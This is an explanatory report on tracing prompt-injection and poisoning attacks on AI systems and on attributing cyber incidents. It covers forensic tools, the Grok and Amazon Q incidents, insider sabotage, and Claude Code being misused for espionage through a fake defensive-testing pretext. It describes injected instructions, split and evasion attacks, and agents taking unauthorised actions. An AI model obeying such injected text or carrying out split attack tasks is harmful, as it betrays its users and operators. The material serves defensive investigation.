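If either planted passage is enough to produce the wrong answer, removing one barely matters, because the other still produces it. If both are needed, testing each one alone shows no effect. The Shapley value, from game theory, handles both cases. To compute it, an investigator adds the passages to an empty input one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much the probability of the wrong answer rises when each passage is added. Each planted passage is added before the other in half of the orders. When either is enough, the first one added raises the probability by 0.90 and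 the second by 0.04, so each averages 0.47. When both are needed, the first has no effect and the second raises the probability by 0.94, which gives the same average. The handbook page scores zero in both cases.

Three passages have six possible orders, but 200 have far too many to try, so researchers sample random orders. Even 20 orders of 200 passages require 4,000 model runs. TracLLM reduces this by testing groups. It would divide 200 passages into eight groups of 25, score each group as if it were a single passage, and keep the five highest-scoring groups. It then halves those groups, scores the halves, and keeps the top five again, repeating until each group is one passage. This takes roughly 1,200 runs instead of 4,000, most of them on much shorter texts.

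Wang, Zou and colleagues tested this on 100 documents, averaging about 11,000 words, from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in each document, divided the text into 100-word passages, and had each method pick five suspect passages. Removing one passage at a time had a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.13, as expected from the first column of the table above, since four copies of the instruction always remained. Shapley values from 20 random orders reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.78 but took 31 minutes per document. TracLLM reached 0.94 and 0.77 in under seven minutes.

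Testing each passage alone took four seconds and did as well as TracLLM, a slower search, because every copy of the instruction worked by itself. So the researchers tried an attack that needed two passages. One stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea.", and the other told the model to ignore the question and output Bob's favourite phrase. Testing passages alone found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. An investigator could reasonably start with the four-second test and use TracLLM if that finds nothing.

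Asking the model which passages it relied on is simpler, but attackers can influence its answer too. On a set of questions from Google searches, GPT-4o cited 88% of the poisoned passages behind its wrong answers. Adding "Do not cite this passage" to the poisoned text reduced that to 50%.

The TracLLM paper also proves that the search will include every responsible passage under certain conditions. The output must appear exactly when at least one of those passages is present, or exactly when all of them are, and the list of suspects must be long enough to hold them. Real models don't fully meet these conditions, but the result suggests that the more reliably an injected text works, the harder it is to hide from this kind of search.

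### Reading the model's attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later tool from the same group, avoids most of these repeated runs by scoring each passage with attention weights, which the model computes anyway. When a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much the earlier token contributes to the calculation.

Averaging the attention weights of all the tokens in a passage works poorly because the meaningful weights tend to sit on a few tokens, often full stops, and the rest are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Attention is also split among passages that promote the same output, so each one looks less important than it is. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace scores a random 40% of the passages, repeats this 30 times and averages the scores. A harmful passage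 stands out more when fewer such passages are in each sample.

On the same MuSiQue test, AttnTrace reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.81 in about 22 seconds. The recall is probably close to the maximum, because the tool could pick only five passages and the five copies touched about six on average. Some instructions ran across the boundary between two passages.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal attention weights, but an investigator can run an open model on the same input and the recorded output. Wang, Geng and colleagues used a Llama model with eight billion parameters to trace answers written by GPT-5, in a test with three planted instructions per document. It found 92% of the affected passages, and removing the five top-ranked passages cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. The open model only has to respond to the same passages as the closed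 one, even if it would write a different answer.

The team also tested AttnTrace on a real case. The newspaper Nikkei had found that researchers at 14 universities were hiding white or tiny text in their papers that asked AI reviewers for positive reviews. The team gave one of these papers to GPT-4o-mini, which strongly recommended accepting it. AttnTrace then searched the 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first.

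An attacker who knows about AttnTrace might try to write text that controls the model while drawing little attention. The researchers tested this by optimising a string of 20 tokens for both goals and placing it before or after the malicious text. The attack still worked up to 98% of the time, but AttnTrace identified the malicious text in every successful case. The test was small, with 50 questions and one planted text in each, and a better attack may exist.

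### Searching a retrieval store

If the harmful passage came from a retrieval store, the investigator has to search not only the input but also the store, which may hold millions of documents. The attacker may have planted documents that the assistant didn't read, and if the operator deletes only the ones behind one bad answer, the next ones in the ranking can take their place.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built the first tool for this, RAGForensics. It needs a user's question and the wrong answer that the user reported:

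1. It retrieves the five documents that the system ranks closest to the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each document tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. It sets the flagged documents aside and retrieves again from what is left.
4. It stops once five documents have passed.

In tests with three attacks on three large collections, the method classified at least 97.4% of the documents correctly. The researchers also use it to check whether the document store caused a wrong answer. They remove the flagged documents and ask the question again. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model. A changed answer shows that the documents affected it, but not that anyone planted them, since an outdated manual could have the same effect.

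The same group soon found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. It relies on a language model's judgement, and poisoned documents can contain instructions that mislead that model too. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it against attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. Against one such attack, it missed 79% of the poisoned documents in one collection and 87% in another. After the researchers deleted everything it had flagged, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time in the first collection and 74% in the second.

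Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion. It ranks the store by similarity to the question and runs the assistant on the first five documents alone, then on the next five, and so on. It stops when half of the blocks have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first block reproduces it and the second doesn't, the search ends there with ten suspects. RAGOrigin then measures three things for each suspect:

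- how close the retriever places it to the question
- how predictable the question becomes to a language model that has read it
- how predictable the wrong answer becomes to that model.

RAGOrigin puts these numbers on a common scale and averages them into one score for each suspect text. It then splits the texts into two clusters by score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned, so it needs no preset threshold.

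Against nine attacks, RAGOrigin missed almost none of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. Since there are at most a few dozen suspect documents per incident, that means about one harmless document is wrongly flagged each time, or fewer. Each search took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

RAGOrigin splits a list of scored passages into two clusters and flags the higher-scoring one, so it would flag passages even if nobody had tampered with the document store. TracLLM and AttnTrace also return five passages, whatever caused the failure. These tools help an investigator who already knows that some text caused the failure. If that is in doubt, the investigator should first remove the flagged passages and ask the question again several times.

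### Instructions in pieces

An attacker can also split an instruction across passages that do nothing on their own. For example, two passages might each hold half of a sentence, while a third tells the model to join the halves and obey the result. Wang, Geng and colleagues compared AttnTrace with the two retrieval-store tools on attacks of this kind, using four pieces at random positions. The table gives precision, then recall. For Natural Questions, the set of questions from Google searches, the attack planted false documents in the retrieval store.

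| Tool | False documents (Natural Questions) | Ordinary injection (MuSiQue) | Split injection (MuSiQue) | Seconds per ordinary injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.94, 0.77 | not tested | 404 |
| RAGForensics | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.53, 0.42 | 0.11, 0.12 | 372 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.81 | 0.33, 0.37 | 9 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.87 | 22 |

RAGOrigin is faster than AttnTrace and just as accurate on ordinary injections, and it is slightly better on false documents. But RAGOrigin and RAGForensics judge each passage separately, and when an attack splits a sentence between passages, each half looks harmless by itself. AttnTrace measures each passage's influence on the answer while other passages are present. Letting it pick ten passages instead of five raised its recall on split attacks to 0.98 and lowered its precision to 0.44. That is worthwhile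 for an investigator, because reading five extra passages of 100 words each takes a few minutes.

The split attack was somewhat artificial. Current models mostly resisted it, so the researchers removed the user's own instruction from the input to make it work. The results show how well each tool traces a split instruction that has succeeded, but they give little evidence of how often one would succeed.

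### Finding the exact words

Even a 100-word passage may be mostly genuine, so RAGCharacter, a tool described in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), narrows the search to a phrase. During normal operation it records the exact text given to the model, including where each retrieved passage begins and ends. When somebody reports a bad answer, it blanks out parts of that text and runs the model again. It tries whole passages first, then sentences, then phrases, and then keeps halving the best phrase while the effect lasts. Each stage has a fixed limit, such as five passages and five sentences, to reduce computation.

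In one example, a user asks for the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage gives Canberra, another explains that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a third is a "reference note" claiming that Australia's capital is Sydney. The assistant answers "Sydney". Blanking out the third passage affects the answer most, and within that passage the sentence "Australia's capital is Sydney" has the strongest effect. Just searching for the word "Sydney" would also have turned up the second passage, which is correct.

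RAGCharacter blanks out text in the recorded input instead of deleting it from the document store. After a deletion, the retriever might return different documents, and the investigator couldn't tell whether the answer changed because the poisoned text was gone or because the input now included other documents.

Cui and Liu score the result by dividing the number of characters that are both planted and marked by the number that are either. If the planted phrase has 30 characters and the tool marks 40, of which 24 are right, the score is 24/46, or 52%. They tested five kinds of attack on two collections with six models, and report that RAGCharacter had the best balance between finding the planted words and leaving other words unmarked. Beyond the cleanup, investigators can search for the exact wording in other documents and other victims' systems.

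By default, the method covers only cases in which the wrong answer appears in a retrieved passage, so it would miss a hidden instruction that made an agent delete files. It also relies on replays, so a single clean result may be due to chance.

### Tracing an agent's failure to its source code

An agent takes in text from many places over many steps, and investigators often don't have the exact input for each step. They usually have a trajectory log, which lists the task, the plan, the tools the agent called and the pages it opened. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) show in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* that this log can be of little use on its own.

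One example involves GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that searches the web and a user's own documents and then writes a report. A user complained that one report contained false information, though others were fine. There were three possible causes: the model had made something up, a web page had misled it, or somebody had poisoned the user's documents. The log showed the question (about Nvidia's share price), the research plan, the pages visited and the calls to the model's provider. The analyst could rule out the first two causes from these entries, but the log didn't show which part of the program had read the poisoned document.

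The analyst then examined the source code, which contained 1,895 function calls that could have brought in outside data. After the analyst discarded those that didn't fit the log, 1,518 remained. A typical one was a line that called "load" on an object, and the analyst had to trace that object back through the code to learn that it read files from the user's document collection. Doing this for all 1,518 would take hours.

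Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten this step. It follows data through the source code from where it enters to where it causes harm. It also sorts the code by the kind of source it handles, such as external (web pages) or internal (documents and memory). Developers label a few functions, and Origin extends the labels to others along the data paths. The analyst can then search for calls that read from internal sources and could have affected the report. In case studies of eight attacks on five applications, this search left one candidate each time, always the correct one. The analyst had 64% to 94% less code to inspect than with the data paths alone.

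Tracing injected text identifies the line of code where it entered the program, by function name, file and line number. Cai and colleagues call this line the compromise entry point. If the program logged what that line read, the investigator can go on to identify the poisoned document among hundreds. Otherwise, the investigator can only tell the developers where to add a log entry for next time. The entry point does not show who had already put the text into the document collection, perhaps weeks earlier and by another route.

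Origin works on applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. It doesn't cover agents like OpenClaw, in which the model decides what to do next.

### Memory poisoning

Many agents save notes from one session to use in later ones. In an attack known as memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false note that can cause harm in a separate session long afterwards. The log of that later session shows the agent reading a note from its own memory. Cai and colleagues point out that sometimes only this second stage is visible, because the attacker changed the stored data without going through the agent.

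The tools above can deal with the second stage. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested TracLLM on an agent that answers questions about health records, with 50 stored memories in its input, three of them poisoned. It found at least 98% of the poisoned memories in each of five versions of the attack. In the strongest version, removing the five top-ranked memories cut the attack's success rate from 93% to zero. But to learn where a poisoned memory came from, the investigator also needs the record of the session in which the agent wrote it. If an agent saved a false instruction from a web page in March and acted on it in May, and its operator keeps logs for only 30 days, the investigator can find the saved instruction but can't use the logs to trace it to the page.

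Injected text is easier to trace in OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, because it keeps nearly all its records in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The agent's long-term memory and daily notes are ordinary text files, and the session transcripts are stored separately. An investigator who finds a suspicious note can search the transcripts for the step that wrote it, then check what the agent had read just before. If no transcript contains that step, someone either deleted a transcript or edited the file without using the agent.

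The study also lists traces that are easy to overlook. OpenClaw can schedule jobs for itself, so an injected instruction might act days later with no message from anyone. It keeps the job definitions and the log of each run in their own files. Old copies of the configuration can show what permissions the agent had, and another file tracks tasks it delegated to temporary helper agents. The detailed runtime logs are in the system's temporary folder, which many Linux computers clear when they restart, so investigators should copy it before anyone restarts the machine. Gruber and Hilgert have published a program that collects and links these files. However, the records may be unreliable, because OpenClaw can run commands on the same machine and a hijacked agent with enough permissions could alter its own transcripts.

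### When a language model reads the logs

Because agent logs are long, an investigator might have another language model read them. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether findings produced this way would stand up as evidence. The study used saved runs of agents in a simulated bank, from an earlier experiment in which an attacker could add text to a document or a transaction description. Before each action, the agents had to list the inputs they based it on.

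In the earlier experiment's 694 runs, 23 agents did something the user hadn't authorised, and the rules couldn't settle another 277 cases. Five of the 23 incidents happened in runs where no injected text had reached the agent, so an investigator who assumed an attack would have been wrong. The records linked the first unauthorised action to a suitable earlier input in only three incidents. The researchers reran one of these to see whether removing the injected text would prevent the incident, but it didn't recur even with the text in place. In a follow-up with other attack texts, four more agents went wrong, and none listed the injected document as a basis for its first unauthorised action.

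For the main test, Yun and colleagues selected 64 runs, regardless of whether anything had gone wrong, and gave the records to two language models, Luna and Sonnet. In one run, the agent read a bill containing an account number and then sent money to that account, citing "in-3" as the basis for the payment. The models had to work out which earlier records contained the account number and which of those the agent had cited. A text search is enough to answer the first question, but the second needs a table showing that "in-3" refers to the bill, which the researchers left out of some versions of the test.

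Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in question. But in 28 cases it couldn't determine which record the agent had cited without the missing table, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet named a record in 26 of those cases, and 22 of its answers were right according to the complete logs. An accuracy check would have counted those 22 as successes, although nothing in Sonnet's evidence supported them.

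Including the table made both models' findings better supported, while renaming the labels alone didn't reliably help. A simple rule-based program given the same records answered these questions correctly by looking up each label in the table and reporting insufficient evidence when there was no entry. For narrow questions like these, an investigator would do better to use such a program than a language model. However, the cases were small and artificial, and real investigations also involve questions that no lookup can answer, such as whether a document influenced the agent without being cited. A language model may still suggest where to look for answers to those questions, but someone has to check each finding against a specific record before it goes into a report.

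## Why does finding the way in rarely name the intruder?

Tracing poisoned data or injected text can lead an investigator to a document, a saved note or a line of code, but the evidence of who put it there is mostly in login records, storage logs and other companies' files.

### From the harmful change to an account

When someone edits a retrieval store or training set directly, without going through the AI application, nothing in the application's logs connects the change to an account. The storage system's own log, if it keeps one, may show who wrote which file, and dated backups can show roughly when the text changed, but both have to be set up beforehand. Cai and colleagues note that even inside the application, developers often log too little, because they didn't foresee which calls would matter or because complete logging slows the program or raises privacy concerns.

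In other cases the record existed but is gone, because the logs expired before anyone noticed the intrusion or an intruder with administrator rights deleted or rewrote them. The investigator then needs a copy that the intruder couldn't reach, such as one on a separate server that receives each log entry as soon as the machine writes it. The tampering may also leave a clue. If a file differs from the official version but still carries its original date, somebody probably reset the date to hide the change.

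### From the account to a person

A correct password proves only that somebody knew it. When a thief uses a stolen one, the log shows an ordinary login by an employee, who becomes the obvious suspect. The device, the network address or evidence that the employee was elsewhere may suggest that someone else logged in. But records of people's whereabouts can also be wrong. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors in a US trade-secrets case said the Google engineer Linwei Ding had an intern use his identity card while he was in China, to make it seem he was working from his office.

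An intruder can also install their own credential. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes a compromised version of Anthropic's coding extension that added a login key to the computers where people installed it. Whoever held the matching private key could then log in as an authorised user. Finding the same key on several victims' machines would link the break-ins, but it wouldn't show who held the private key.

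Service accounts cause a different problem. Programs use these accounts to reach databases or other services, and several people may know the password or be able to read it in a configuration file. The log correctly records which account acted, but any of its users could have been responsible. Separate credentials for each person and program would avoid the ambiguity. Without them, investigators have to rely on network addresses and records from the users' own machines. Shared credentials also played a part in the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

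An ordinary computer-intrusion case from Taiwan shows how weak that evidence can be in court. In the Taoyuan District Court case *刑事判決 113年度易字第1166號*, prosecutors accused a former employee of logging in to his old company's server two months after he left. They had the account name, "test", the network address, and the time of the login to the minute. The man knew the password from his job. The court acquitted him, noting that judges may not fill gaps in the proof with conjecture.

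An account on a public website may not be tied to a verified person. Many services require only an email address, so someone can open an account, use it once and abandon it. An intruder can also take over an account or project that already has a good reputation. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) reports that attackers took control of abandoned projects in a community-maintained software collection for Arch Linux and altered more than 400 packages, which kept their familiar names. The company that hosts the accounts may have sign-up addresses, login records and recovery phone numbers, but it will usually release them only in response to a court order. Investigators can sometimes make progress without one by finding the same username or email address on another site where its owner was less careful.

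In Lin's example, the intruder works through other people's computers in Arkansas and Greece. Each computer records only the address of the one before it, so investigators need the logs of every relay in turn. If a relay is in another country, they may need help from its authorities, and the logs may expire while they wait. A single relay without logs can stop the trace, unless a network provider recorded the traffic on both sides of it.

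Sometimes nobody had to break in, because anyone can edit a wiki, post on a forum or submit code to an open-source project. The edit history may show which account added a harmful passage and when, but adding text was allowed, and the author may have been joking, like the Reddit user who recommended glue on pizza. The investigator therefore has to establish the author's intention as well as their identity. One odd passage would not suggest a plan, but similar passages posted from several new accounts shortly before a known data collection would.

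### Grok, Amazon Q and XZ Utils

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on X. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also said this person had bypassed its code review for prompt changes, and that it promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

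xAI knew when the change was made, what text had changed and which procedure had failed, and its remedy suggests that it suspected an employee. It published no name. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Since xAI could date the change to the quarter hour, it could probably also see which account made it. It may well have identified the person and withheld the name, but outsiders can't check.

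After the incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). Anyone can now compare versions of the prompt, but that doesn't reveal which employee changed it.

The Amazon case involved an outsider. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their editor. On 17 July 2025 Amazon released a version containing a prompt that told the assistant to wipe data. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) reports that the company did not know until security researchers reported a problem on 23 July, and that it released a clean version the next day.

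According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the configuration of an automated build service contained a GitHub access token with more permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in the extension. A syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS could identify the token, the altered code and the affected version. But the token belonged to a build service rather than a person, and the intruder had first approached the project from what mbgsec calls "a random account".

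BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code Compromised* reports that the intruder contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". The most promising leads were therefore the messages to the journalists and GitHub's records of the account, and Amazon controlled neither. The AWS bulletin, last updated on 25 July 2025, does not name the intruder.

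The backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many versions of Linux rely on, had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that even years of detailed records may not reveal who someone is. A developer using the name Jia Tan joined the project and spent about two years submitting fixes and improvements. Akamai's *Backdoor no XZ Utils* describes how apparently fake accounts meanwhile sent the original maintainer so many requests and complaints that he needed help. Jia Tan received permission to change the code, and later to publish releases.

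In 2024 it emerged that Jia Tan had used these rights to add a back door that would have let an attacker run commands on affected computers. Parts of it were only in the packaged releases, so people reading the public repository would not have seen them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door after noticing a half-second delay when he logged in to a test machine, as FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (2026) recounts.

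The project had deliberately given Jia Tan access, so investigators knew which account was responsible but had no stolen password to trace. The other developers had judged Jia Tan by the quality of the work and never needed to know who was doing it. Akamai considers such a patient operation typical of state-backed attackers, but reports no attribution to a particular state. In July 2026 FOSS Force still described the person's identity as unknown.

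### The ByteDance intern

Investigators at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did identify a person, an intern named Tian Keyu, whom the company dismissed in August 2024 for interfering with colleagues' model training. Tian gave his version on a podcast in October 2026, and former colleagues then published a detailed reply. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reconstructs the events mainly from that reply, so it gives one side's account. Tian had not publicly answered the reply's details when the article appeared.

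According to the colleagues, the trouble began in March 2024 in LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. Somebody corrupted the model's text training data in storage that the whole group shared. The researcher in charge spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system, which he suspected was losing data. Training recovered when he replaced the shared copy with a new download of the original data and restricted access to it. He had fixed the problem without learning that a person had caused it.

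From May to July, runs of a much larger video project, Goku, kept failing at unpredictable times. One machine out of about 100 would produce absurd numbers, then work perfectly when engineers tested it alone. An intermittent hardware fault behaves the same way, and the team considered faulty network equipment among other causes. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked on the problem around the clock. Tian attended the debugging meetings, and the colleagues believe he used what he heard there to avoid detection.

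On 30 July, an engineer examined a machine that had failed repeatedly and found that somebody had altered a standard software library on it. The machine's login log showed that, apart from the people responsible for it, only Tian had logged in during the relevant period. He told his manager that he had logged in to study the code. The next day, investigators found programs in his personal directory that matched the faults of the previous months. One of them reset the dates of altered files, which would have misled anyone relying on them, but the login log had survived.

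None of this evidence would have been conclusive alone. Tian might have logged in for the reason he gave, or somebody else might have used his account. *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉* (廖, 2024), a report for the news site ETtoday, quotes ByteDance staff who said that Tian repeatedly denied responsibility after his dismissal, blamed another intern, and complained to the police about false rumours.

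By October 2026 Tian no longer disputed that he had interfered. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports his claim that he stopped or stalled another intern's programs about five times in ten days because that intern had been shutting down other people's jobs. The colleagues describe sabotage of two projects over at least four months. ByteDance's original notice put the events in June and July 2024. Phoenix found that two of the three people vouching for the colleagues' document were joint first authors of the Goku paper. They had therefore probably seen the failures themselves, but that doesn't confirm that Tian caused every one.

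ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about US$1.1 million, and a public apology. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger damages claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026.

### What made the difference

ByteDance had given Tian his account and knew who he was, so the login log led to a short list of real people. The company also held the rest of the evidence, so it could search his directory, compare the programs with the failures and question him within two days and without a court order. In the Amazon case, at least three organisations held parts of the evidence. For XZ Utils, the host of the code might have had login records, but the project had nothing that tied the name Jia Tan to a person.

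The ByteDance case wasn't easy to solve, even with verified accounts. If the colleagues are right, the sabotage continued for more than four months before somebody happened to look inside the right machine. Other insiders may have done similar damage that their colleagues blamed on bad hardware, and those cases would be missing from a comparison like this one. The Grok incident also suggests that an employer can know who was responsible without telling anyone. Details of the ByteDance case became public largely because the company sued and both sides later argued about it in the open.

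IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports on another insider case, Beijing's first criminal conviction for damaging an AI model. The defendant, surnamed Wang, was an algorithm engineer at a company whose AI department made short dramas. He received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan.

### When persistence, money or a court order helps

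Intruders who keep coming back leave more traces, those who want money have to receive it somewhere, and courts can order companies to hand over records that a victim could not see. Persistence counted against Ding, the Google engineer with the borrowed identity card. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI hardware and software to his personal cloud account over about a year. They also had evidence of his dealings with investors and of the company he founded in China to train large AI models. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports a sentence of 12 months less one day, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

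The jury had also convicted Ding of economic espionage, but in August the judge overturned that part of the verdict because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trial established beyond reasonable doubt who took which files, but not whom he meant to help. Ding was also an employee using accounts that led back to him, so his case doesn't show that the same methods would find an outsider with a throwaway account.

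Legal process can reach outsiders too, especially when they run a business. In June 2026 Ankura described how the FBI, working with Google and the security group Black Lotus Labs, shut down Outsider Enterprise, a service that sold ready-made tools for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card details). The service had operated since at least 2023, with customers, servers and payments. The authorities seized its administration servers, about $100,000 in cryptocurrency and a Telegram bot that held customer data. Those records could lead to the service's customers, although some may have given false names.

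Selling stolen data or a criminal service creates this kind of trail, but planting text in a public dataset doesn't necessarily. The person who altered Amazon's extension asked for publicity, not payment, and their code failed before it did damage that might have justified a larger investigation. Jia Tan did persist for years, but investigators still don't know who was behind that name. When investigators can't identify a person, they may still be able to link an attack to a known group by its methods. After intruders hijacked software updates for the text editor Notepad++ through its hosting provider, the security company Rapid7 attributed the attack to a China-linked group called Lotus Blossom with medium confidence, according to The Hacker News' *Notepad++ Hosting Breach Attributed to China-Linked Lotus Blossom Hacking Group* (2026).

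## How do investigators attribute cyber campaigns that use or target AI systems?

Investigators usually start attributing a cyber campaign by working out which incidents were the work of the same people. A single break-in may leave a server address and a piece of malware, but over twenty break-ins the attackers may also have reused a password or registered a domain with a real email address. Rapid7 could link the Notepad++ attack to Lotus Blossom only because analysts already knew the group from earlier attacks.

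### Grouping incidents

Many analysts attribute campaigns with the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. It describes each step of an intrusion by four features: the adversary, the infrastructure (such as servers, domains and accounts), the capability (malware and techniques) and the victim. The adversary is usually unknown at first. Analysts use what they know about one feature to find out about another. For example, malware on a victim's computer leads to the server it contacts, and that server's other connections lead to more victims. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes how victims can take the same step. An organisation that finds a known campaign's tools or attacking computers in its own records can infer that the campaign reached it. Security companies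 publish such clues, called indicators of compromise, so that others can make the comparison.

Here are four invented incidents:

| Incident | Infrastructure | Capability | Victim | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Server 1 | Private malware | A ministry | Deletes logs before leaving |
| B | Server 1, in the same week | Free hacking tool | A defence company | Deletes logs before leaving |
| C | Server 2, rented with the same email address as server 1 | The same private malware as A | An embassy | Unknown |
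| D | A commercial VPN | The same free tool as B | A chain of shops | Demands a ransom |

A and C belong together because they share an email address and malware that nobody else is known to have. B belongs with them because of the server and the deleted logs. D shares only a tool that anyone can download, so it is left out of the group. The adversary is still unidentified, but the three victims suggest an interest in government and defence.

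This grouping could change if server 1 turns out to be a relay that its owner rents to many customers. A and B would then share only a habit, and B would probably no longer belong in the group. A and C would still share the malware.

### How sure is "high confidence"?

To connect a group to a government or company, investigators have to compare rival explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, recommended listing every plausible explanation, checking each piece of evidence against all of them, and favouring the one with the least evidence against it. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help investigators choose between them. For example, Chinese-language comments in malware could come from a Chinese state group, a Chinese criminal, or somebody pretending to be either.

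The office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies set out three levels of confidence in its 2018 guide to cyber attribution:

- High: the evidence as a whole leaves no reasonable alternative.
- Moderate: the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- Low: more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

The agencies express probability on a separate scale, where "likely" means 55% to 80%. An analyst can therefore judge something likely with low confidence if the little evidence available points that way. Companies have adopted the same words but don't have to define them the same way.

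Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its rules for attribution in July 2025. Its analysts grade each piece of evidence for the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information. They first put related incidents into an activity cluster, which may become a temporary group and then, with enough evidence, a named one. Unit 42 took more than two years to move the group it now calls Phantom Taurus from a cluster to a named group.

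### The forged clue in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware took down the Games' website and Wi-Fi, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found that parts of its code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, while other parts resembled tools linked to China or Russia.

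The most precise clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called the Rich header, that lists the tools used to build it. The security company Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in earlier Lazarus malware. But its researchers then found that the header listed much older tools than those that had built the program, so somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware.

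Faking a network of servers used over several years is much harder than copying a few bytes, which takes almost no effort. According to Andy Greenberg's 2019 account in *Wired*, Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, investigated the Olympic Destroyer malware by starting from an infected Word document instead of the malware's code. He traced the servers behind similar documents to a domain that hackers had also used in 2016 against US state election boards. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence with a series of attacks, including Olympic Destroyer.

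### What a model's provider can see

A model's provider can see the account behind a session, payments, network addresses and the text of the attackers' requests, but only for its own models. *Who Owns This Agent?* mentions a lone operator who combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies, so neither company would have had the full record.

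Account records can also point to the wrong person. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members logged in to AI services with customers' credentials they had found exposed in public sources. They altered what the services could do and resold access to people who made banned content, including sexual images of celebrities.

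Microsoft made progress by going to court. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which allowed it to seize a website that the network depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January, the network's members discussed the case on channels that Microsoft was monitoring and speculated about who the ten were. One post said that "Fiz" had leaked his real name on code-sharing sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Others emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame fellow members. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as the main developers of the tools.

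Microsoft named four people, but these are allegations in a civil lawsuit. It withheld the names of two others, in Illinois and Florida, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Its announcement gives no confidence level and doesn't explain how Microsoft confirmed each name. Tips from people trying to shift the blame need careful checking.

### The Claude Code espionage campaign

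In November 2025, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the attack into tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

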